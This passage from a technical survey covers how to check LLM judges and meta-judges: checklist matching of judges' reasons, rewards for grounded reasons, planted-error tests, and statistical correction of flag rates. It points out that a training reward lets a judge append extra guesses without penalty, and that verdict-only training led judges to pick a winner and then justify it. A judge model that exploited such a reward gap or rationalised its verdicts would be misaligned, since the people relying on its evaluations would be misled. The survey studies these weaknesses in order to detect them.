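| B labels each ad as an option | Yes | Yes | No |
| A misspells "advance" | Yes | No | No |

The last three reasons get the same score on the checklist, although only the last is invented. Checking the reasons against the answers would catch the invented one, but it would pass a judge that mentioned only the labels. A low rationale consistency score therefore doesn't mean that the reasoning is ungrounded, and detecting ungrounded reasons requires a separate check.

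### Training a judge on the checklist

Wang and colleagues also used the checklists to train judges. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong. Otherwise it is the average precision of the judge's reasons, which is higher when the matched reasons come early in the list. For each matched reason, they calculate the share of reasons up to that position that are matches, then add these shares and divide by the number of points in the human checklist.

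Suppose there are four human points, and a judge with the correct verdict finds three of them and invents two other reasons.

| Order of the reasons | Score in the tests | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Three matches, then two inventions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two inventions, then three matches | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The training reward penalizes invented reasons at the start of the list, but not those after the last match. Since the training doesn't limit the number of reasons, a judge can add guesses at the end without risk, and a guess that happens to match raises its reward.

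Judges trained this way nevertheless gave better verdicts than judges trained on verdicts alone.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

As with the meta-verifier's reward for proofs, the second group received more information from humans about each example, which may explain some of the gain. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge's verdicts stopped following from them.

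Training also changed how many human points a judge recovered. On HelpSteer3, rationale consistency was 25% before training, 21% after training on verdicts alone and 37% after training on both verdicts and reasons. On 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators, the figures were 24%, 17% and 25%. Rewarding reasons prevented the decline on the creative-writing pairs but hardly improved on the untrained model, so much of the gain on HelpSteer3 may come from learning what its annotators tend to mention.

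The judge trained on verdicts alone often seemed to choose a winner and then praise it. According to DeepSeek-R1's labels, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, the share fell to 0.05%.

Lai and colleagues found a similar decline. Training on verdicts alone raised the share of correct verdicts whose reasons didn't match the human checklist in five of six comparisons (two models on three datasets). For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, the share rose from 40.0% to 46.9%, while a reward that also required matching reasons reduced it to 29.2%.

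They then used several judges to train other models. Those models' average performance had a correlation of 0.95 with how often the judge was right for reasons that matched the checklist, and only 0.37 with how often it was right regardless of its reasons. This is weaker evidence for checking reasons than it seems. Across the six judges with published results for the models they trained, the correlations work out to 0.90 and 0.81, so the large difference comes mainly from RRM-32B, whose model deteriorated badly during training.

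### Pairs without human reasons

Human checklists are expensive. The annotators for *PRIMEAPE* took an average of 12 minutes to compare two answers on five criteria and explain their choices, which comes to about $5 per pair at $25 an hour. A person who has written down why one answer is better has also already given a verdict, which leaves little for a judge or meta-judge to do. Like expert error annotations for proofs, human checklists are therefore more useful for training and testing judges than for filtering new judgments.

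The cost of human critiques also limits training. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of 60,000 pairs with a known preference, but only 12,000 had human critiques. A reward based on rationale consistency could use only those 12,000. Across seven benchmarks, training with this reward averaged about the same as verdict-only training for one model (65.9%) and slightly lower for another (66.6% against 67.4%). Verdict-only training used five times as many pairs, so these results don't show that rewarding reasons is useless.

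To use the other 48,000 pairs, Li and colleagues trained a model on the human critiques to write a checklist for any pair. A second model then marks each point as matched, missing or misstated by the judge. If m, u and e are the numbers of points in each category, the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A judge that gets three of four points right scores 0.86 if it omits the fourth and 0.75 if it misstates it. This penalizes some false claims, but inventing a fault that concerns none of the four points still doesn't lower the score.

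With these checklists, the two models averaged 69.2% and 70.3%. When the team limited the feedback on reasons to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, the second model's average fell to 67.4%, no better than with training on verdicts alone. The generated checklists therefore seem essential to the gain.

However, no human critique supports those extra checklists. On the extra pairs, the model that writes the checklists earns more reward when its checklist ranks judgments with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. A list of superficial features could also do this if those features predicted the preference. There is some evidence that this did not happen. On pairs that do have human critiques, GPT-5.5 rated the reasons as unreliable for 17% of correct verdicts with the full method, and for 22% when the extra pairs provided no feedback on reasons.

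### Judgments that don't contradict themselves

Without human reasons, a meta-judge can still check whether a judge's reasons support its verdict. But the automatic test in *PRIMEAPE* suggests that most wrong verdicts would pass this check, and human review suggests that even more would.

The benchmark's developers read 390 judge rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the answers, and recorded which answer each rationale favoured. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human preference, they found that 87% of the rationales favoured the judge's choice and 2% favoured the human one. When the verdict matched the human preference, 85% of the rationales favoured the judge's choice. Rationales for wrong verdicts were therefore as clear about their conclusion as those for correct ones.

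The readers could also flag a rationale whose reasons clearly favoured a different answer from its stated conclusion. They flagged only 7 of the 390 rationales (1.8%). Wrong verdicts accounted for 194 of the rationales. Even if all seven flags were among these, a meta-judge that flagged the same rationales would catch less than 4% of the wrong verdicts.

The definition of a contradiction was narrow. Readers were told not to flag weak or incomplete reasons and not to check facts, so the 1.8% doesn't measure how often the reasons were poor. A "wrong" verdict also means only that the judge disagreed with a single annotator, whose preference may be debatable. Even with these caveats, searching for contradictions isn't a good filter, because a judge that misunderstands an answer will usually give reasons that fit its misunderstanding.

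Comparing the rationales with human reasons revealed a larger difference. By an automatic measure, rationales for correct verdicts covered an average of 36% to 39% of the human reasoning, while those for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23%. These figures cover six languages and exclude Yoruba, because the model used for the measure often couldn't identify which answer a Yoruba rationale favoured. The gap is partly inevitable, since a judge that picks the other answer will usually give different reasons. The team also didn't validate the measure against human ratings.

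A meta-judge can check the answers themselves without human reasons. For the advertisements, it could count the characters in each ad and search both answers for "Tips". It would find that the ads in o3-mini's preferred answer do stay within 100 characters, although o3-mini had only repeated the claim in the heading.

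## Testing and correcting the filter itself

Testing a meta-judge requires judgments whose quality is already known. People can get these by labeling real judgments or by planting errors in sound ones. Researchers have mostly used these methods to test ordinary judges, so the methods usually need some adaptation for meta-judges.

### Labelling cases that the filter passed

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied how compressing language models affects their answers to financial questions. They used a DeepSeek model to mark the answers right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 then marked 3,000 of the answers without access to DeepSeek's verdicts, and the two models disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements without knowing either model's verdict. With the two groups weighted by their frequency, the researcher's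 labels matched DeepSeek's verdicts on 91.4% of answers and Claude's on 90.0%.

Ye and colleagues were choosing between two judges, but the same data can also show how well Claude would work as a meta-judge if each disagreement counted as a flag on DeepSeek's verdict. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | DeepSeek wrong | DeepSeek right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude disagreed (flagged) | 105 | 147 | 252 |
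| Claude agreed (kept) | 153 | 2,595 | 2,748 |
| All | 258 | 2,742 | 3,000 |

Claude's catch rate would be 41% and its false-alarm rate 5%. Claude made the same mistake in more than half of the cases DeepSeek got wrong.

If the researcher had labelled only the disagreements, they would have missed those 153 shared errors. Their estimate of DeepSeek's accuracy would have been 96.5% if they counted every agreement as correct, or 58% if they used the disagreements alone. Even with both groups labelled, the weights are essential, because DeepSeek's unweighted accuracy on the 504 labelled answers is only about 76%.

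The estimate of shared errors is imprecise because it is based on about 14 errors in the sample, and each labelled agreement represents about 11 answers. The true total could be anywhere from about 90 to 250, so the catch rate could be as low as 30% or as high as 54%. The labels also come from one person.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a meta-judge at Netflix with people. LLM judges there check short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. When a judge and a human rater both reject an explanation, the meta-judge decides whether they did so for the same reason. People also judged 300 of these cases, and the meta-judge agreed with them 98.6% of the time.

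The paper doesn't report how many of the 300 cases had mismatched reasons. If only six did, a meta-judge that always reported a match would score 98%. Kong and colleagues caution that comparing reasons is simpler than judging an explanation, and that their judge and meta-judge come from the same model family.

They also tested whether the meta-judge's findings could help improve the judges. A model rewrote the judges' instructions after reading their mistakes, with or without the cases in which the meta-judge had found mismatched reasons. Including those cases helped the judges catch more bad explanations on two of three criteria, though on one of the two they also rejected more good ones. On the third, the original instructions already worked well and neither method helped much.

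Netflix continued to check its judges during a five-week trial. Each week, people labelled about 300 explanations drawn from those that had passed unchanged, passed after revision or failed. A similar audit of a meta-judge would sample judgments that it kept, discounted and discarded. The Netflix team raised an alert if a judge's score fell more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's. This threshold allows for difficult samples, but it also means that a worse judge may not trigger an alert when the raters disagree more.

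### Planting a false citation

Planting errors takes less work than collecting human labels because the tester already knows what is wrong. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to design metamorphic tests, which change a text in a known way and check whether the judge's score moves as it should. In one test, Claude took a neutral report and added a sentence comparing a residents' association to a daycare room. The sentence was insulting, though it contained no swearing, so the toxicity score should not fall by more than a small allowance for noise.

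Each test had to pass three checks. The proposed change had to suit the judge's criterion, the edited text had to contain that change, and the expected effect on the score had to apply to that text. Claude proposed 133 kinds of change for five judges, and 108 suited the criterion. In 29% of the cases written for those 108, the text didn't contain the intended change. Without the checks, a tester might have blamed the judge for missing errors that weren't there.

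Ludwick and Hsiao also ranked 11 models by how often they passed the tests for faithfulness to a source. This ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on a human-labelled benchmark, compared with 0.10 for a rival tool that uses a fixed list of changes. With only 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5. GPT-5.2 did the validity checks, and people didn't check its decisions.

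Ludwick and Hsiao didn't test meta-judges, but the approach is easy to extend. Suppose an assistant searches the timetable once, finds trains at 21:12 and 21:45, and correctly tells the traveller that the last one leaves at 21:45. The judge gives it 5 out of 5 because "the timetable search lists departures at 21:12 and 21:45". A tester could make four edits:

| Edit | What changes | Expected meta-score |
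|---|---|---|
| False citation | The rationale adds that "a second search confirms the 21:45". | Falls |
| True addition | The rationale adds that "the search covers the right route". | Stays the same |
| Rewording | The rationale cites the same search in different words. | Stays the same |
| Altered record | The judgment is unchanged, but 21:45 is missing from the tool results. | Falls |

The false citation leaves the verdict correct, so it tests whether the meta-judge checks the reasons as well as the verdict. The true addition and the rewording test whether it also penalizes harmless edits. Altering the record leaves the judge's words the same in both versions, so the meta-judge can't detect the error from an odd phrase.

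The test for a false citation should require the meta-judge's score to fall by a definite amount, such as from 5 to 3 or below. If it required only that the score not rise, a meta-judge that gave every judgment a 5 would pass. The toxicity example has this weakness. It requires only that the score not go down, so a judge that gave every text the same score would pass.

The meta-judge must not know which judgments contain planted errors. In their planted-error experiment, Selvam and Ghosh gave the original and replacement values to a separate labelling model but not to the judges. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues gave the planted error only to their rationale checker. A similar checker could read the meta-judge's explanation to see whether it lowered its score because of the planted error. If the error is a false citation, for example, a meta-judge that lowers its score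 because the rationale is too short hasn't caught it.

### Natural errors are often harder to catch

Models can be good at finding planted errors. *C2-Faith* (2026) had a model replace one step near the middle of each sound chain of reasoning with a plausible but illogical version. All three judges tested caught 79.8% of these changes. Jain and colleagues' validators mostly caught less than 25% of the bad feedback that models had written unprompted. The tasks and models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect planted errors to be easier to catch.

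A planted error usually contradicts something specific, such as the previous step or a search result, while natural errors can depend on several parts of a conversation. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. The judge was better at detecting faults within one reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language. It was worse at detecting an item in the basket that the customer never ordered, or a "confirm" that referred to an offer three turns earlier.

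Other judging errors are a matter of degree. In *RealMath-Eval*, experts reviewed cases in which a judge's mark for a student's work differed from the human mark by at least two points. They sorted the causes into four groups, including how seriously the judge treated a student's error and whether it recognized a student's insight. Such judging errors are hard to plant because the judge's facts may all be correct.

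A meta-judge similar to the judge may share its natural errors, so it probably catches a higher share of planted errors than of natural ones. Planted errors are still useful for ruling out weak meta-judges, and testers can make the test more realistic by adding ungrounded judgments found in human audits.

Both kinds of test should cover the whole system. In one batch of 100 conversations, the ordering agent's quality gate flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem largely to the software. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and failed automatic checks. Similarly, a meta-judge could spot every false citation, but the system would still keep those judgments if its software ignored the meta-judge's findings.

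### Adding the uncertainty in the error rates

The equation given earlier converts the flag rate into an estimate of the share of bad judgments, using the estimated catch rate and false-alarm rate. Because those two rates come from limited samples, the final estimate needs to reflect their uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, shows how to do this for a judge that marks answers right or wrong. The same method works for a meta-judge that flags or passes judgments.

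Let r be the flag rate among n judgments, and let b, c and f again be the base rate of bad judgments, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. If people have labelled u sound judgments and v bad ones to measure f and c, the variance of the estimated base rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/u + b² × c(1 − c)/v] / (c − f)²

The terms in the square brackets account for chance variation in the flag rate, the false-alarm rate and the catch rate. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations (the square root of the variance) on either side of the estimate. The method also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each labelled group. If a meta-judge raises no false alarms on 40 sound judgments, its estimated false-alarm rate is then 1 in 42, so the interval doesn't treat the rate as exactly zero.

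Suppose a meta-judge catches 80% of bad judgments, falsely flags 10% of sound ones, and flags 255 of 1,500 judgments. After correcting for those two rates, an estimated 10% of the judgments are bad. The margin of error on this estimate would be about 3 percentage points if the two rates were known exactly, but about 8 points if they were estimated from 100 sound and 100 bad labelled judgments. Most of the extra uncertainty would come from the false-alarm rate, so when bad judgments are rare, most of the labels should go to sound ones.

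The correction is often a poor use of labels. The table compares four ways to use 200 labels in this example and leaves out the small-sample adjustment.

| Use of the labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Label 100 sound and 100 bad judgments, then correct the flag rate | ±8 points |
| Label 200 random judgments, then correct the flag rate | ±7 points |
| Label 200 random judgments and count the bad ones | ±4 points |
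| Label 100 flagged and 100 passed judgments, then weight by frequency | ±3 points |

Counting the bad judgments in a random sample gives a more precise estimate of their rate than using the same labels to correct the meta-judge. Labelling flagged and passed judgments separately, as in Ye and colleagues' audit, is even more precise.

Lee and colleagues derive when the correction does better than counting. If a judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case and the test set is very large, the judge needs an accuracy of about 93% at a base rate of 10%, and just over 97% at a base rate of 3%. They tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve on counting. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

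The correction's main advantage is that people can reuse the labels when the base rate changes. An audit describes only the batch it sampled, but the catch rate and false-alarm rate can still apply to later batches if the meta-judge behaves the same way on them.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by c − f, the gap between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. If the meta-judge flags bad judgments only slightly more often than sound ones, this gap is small, and even small errors in the rates have a large effect on the corrected result.

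Suppose the true base rate and the false-alarm rate are both 10%, but a test measures the false-alarm rate as 9% or 11%. With a catch rate of 80%, the estimated base rate is about 11% or 9%, respectively. With a catch rate of 20%, it is about 18% or 0%. If the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate, the flags carry no information about the base rate, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* excludes this case from its analysis.

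Real judges can come close to this point. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large accepted one model's correct biology answers only 9 percentage points more often than its incorrect ones, with an interval from −6 to 25. In the paper's simulations, correcting one model's score with error rates measured on another model's answers could make the estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected. In one real comparison, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

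The estimate is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when flags are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The study sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the model's raw rate is below this false-alarm rate. If TravelBench's meta-judge had the same error rates, its 3.3% flag rate would imply that only 0.2% of judgments were bad. That estimate would rise to 1.4% with one fewer false alarm among the 94 pairs and fall to zero with one more.

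The interval should make it obvious when evidence is this weak. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected an apparent difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The estimate fell to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, and the paper concludes that this estimate can't support a headline result. It recommends having raters compare both conditions directly when feasible.

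### Recalibrating scores can remove information

While these corrections adjust an average, recalibration changes individual scores, typically to match human ratings better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Who Judges the Judge?* with Jury-on-Demand, a system with a pool of ten judges. For each text, small predictive models use features such as length and vocabulary to estimate which judges will agree with people. The system then averages the scores of the judges predicted to be most reliable, weighting each score by the judge's predicted reliability.

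On one test of whether answers were grounded in retrieved documents, the weighted system's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. The system read no rationales, so a meta-judge that reads them should have to beat such a system to justify its cost.

Recalibration was less successful. Li and colleagues used isotonic calibration, which replaces each of a judge's scores with a value based on human ratings of the items given that score, without reversing the order of any two scores. On one dataset of ratings for summary completeness, this changed many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 5s to 4s, and its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

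The paper attributes the lower correlation to the new scores underestimating the human ratings. But lowering every score while keeping the same order can't change a rank correlation, so the loss probably came from giving different scores the same new value. Suppose people give an average of 4.3 to summaries that the judge scores 5, and 3.9 to those it scores 4. Replacing both scores with 4 makes them more accurate on average, but they no longer show which summaries are better. In one extreme case, recalibrating Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores on a dataset made them all the same, though the original scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the human ratings.

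Recalibration sometimes helped. Across the summary datasets combined, it raised the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.46 to 0.51, perhaps because calibrating each dataset separately made their scores more comparable. For the whole system, it raised the correlation on groundedness from 0.67 to 0.69 but lowered it on completeness from 0.49 to 0.46.

### Calibrating a panel or removing its weaker judges

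*Calibrate, Don't Curate*, the study by Li mentioned earlier, supports a different kind of calibration, which weights each judge's vote by that judge's record on labelled pairs and then adjusts the combined probability to fit the labels. The study applies this method to four benchmarks, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. A judge that is right 30% of the time can be as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the method can reverse its votes.

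Before the final adjustment, removing weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, the three best judges were right 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. After the adjustment, the full panel had a lower log loss than the top three or top five judges on all four benchmarks. On one benchmark, the full panel needed 75 labels to reach a loss of 0.01, while the top five needed more than 300. On another, where the panel included two judges that were worse than chance, the top ten did slightly better than the full panel.

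However, these losses look too low. A wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so an average of 0.016 on JudgeBench means that at most 2.3% of verdicts were wrong. The full panel had been wrong on 26% of pairs before the adjustment, and adjusting its probabilities shouldn't normally correct that many verdicts. A simple majority vote also ended with almost the same loss on JudgeBench (0.023) and RewardBench (0.020), although its accuracy had been 70% on the first and 90% on the second.

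One possible explanation is that the data nearly always used the same code for the better answer, so the adjustment could learn the code without relying on the judges. Unless someone rules this out, the experiment is weak evidence for keeping poor judges. The theoretical argument still holds, since extra votes can't make an ideal forecast worse, but it assumes the judges' reliability is known, and estimating that reliability requires labels.

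### Choosing between discarding, discounting and recalibrating

Discarding the judgments that the filter rejects requires the fewest labels. The developer has to know what share of the kept judgments are bad. If 59 randomly chosen kept judgments were labelled and none were bad, the upper limit on that share would be about 5%, with 95% confidence. Labelling some of the discarded judgments would also show how many sound ones the filter removes and whether they come mainly from hard cases.

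TravelBench discounts a judgment by multiplying the assistant's score by the meta-judge's rating, while Jury-on-Demand changes how much each judge's score counts in an average. Suppose an assistant gets 0.8 on each of three tasks, and the meta-judge gives one of those judgments a rating of 2, which becomes a multiplier of 0.4. Multiplying lowers the assistant's average to 0.64, even though doubt about a judgment isn't evidence that the assistant did badly. Using 0.4 as a weight leaves the average at 0.8.

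Multiplying is justified only if the rating predicts how much the judge overrated the assistant. To check this, people must score the assistant's work themselves, which takes longer than deciding whether a judgment is sound. Weighting needs only an estimate of how reliable each judgment is, though it still gives more influence to the kinds of task that are easy to judge.

Recalibrating the meta-judge's ratings requires the most labels, because each rating needs its own estimate. TravelBench's meta-judge gave a rating of 2 to only six judgments. Even if people found all six bad, up to 39% of judgments with that rating could still be sound. Combining all the ratings below 5 would give a more reliable estimate, but it would treat a 4 and a 1 alike.

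PRIMEAPE's annotators needed 12 minutes per comparison, and at that rate 200 labels would take 40 hours. A developer who changes the meta-judge can test the new one on the same labelled judgments. If the judge changes, human scores for the assistant's work remain valid, but people have to check the new judge's reasons.
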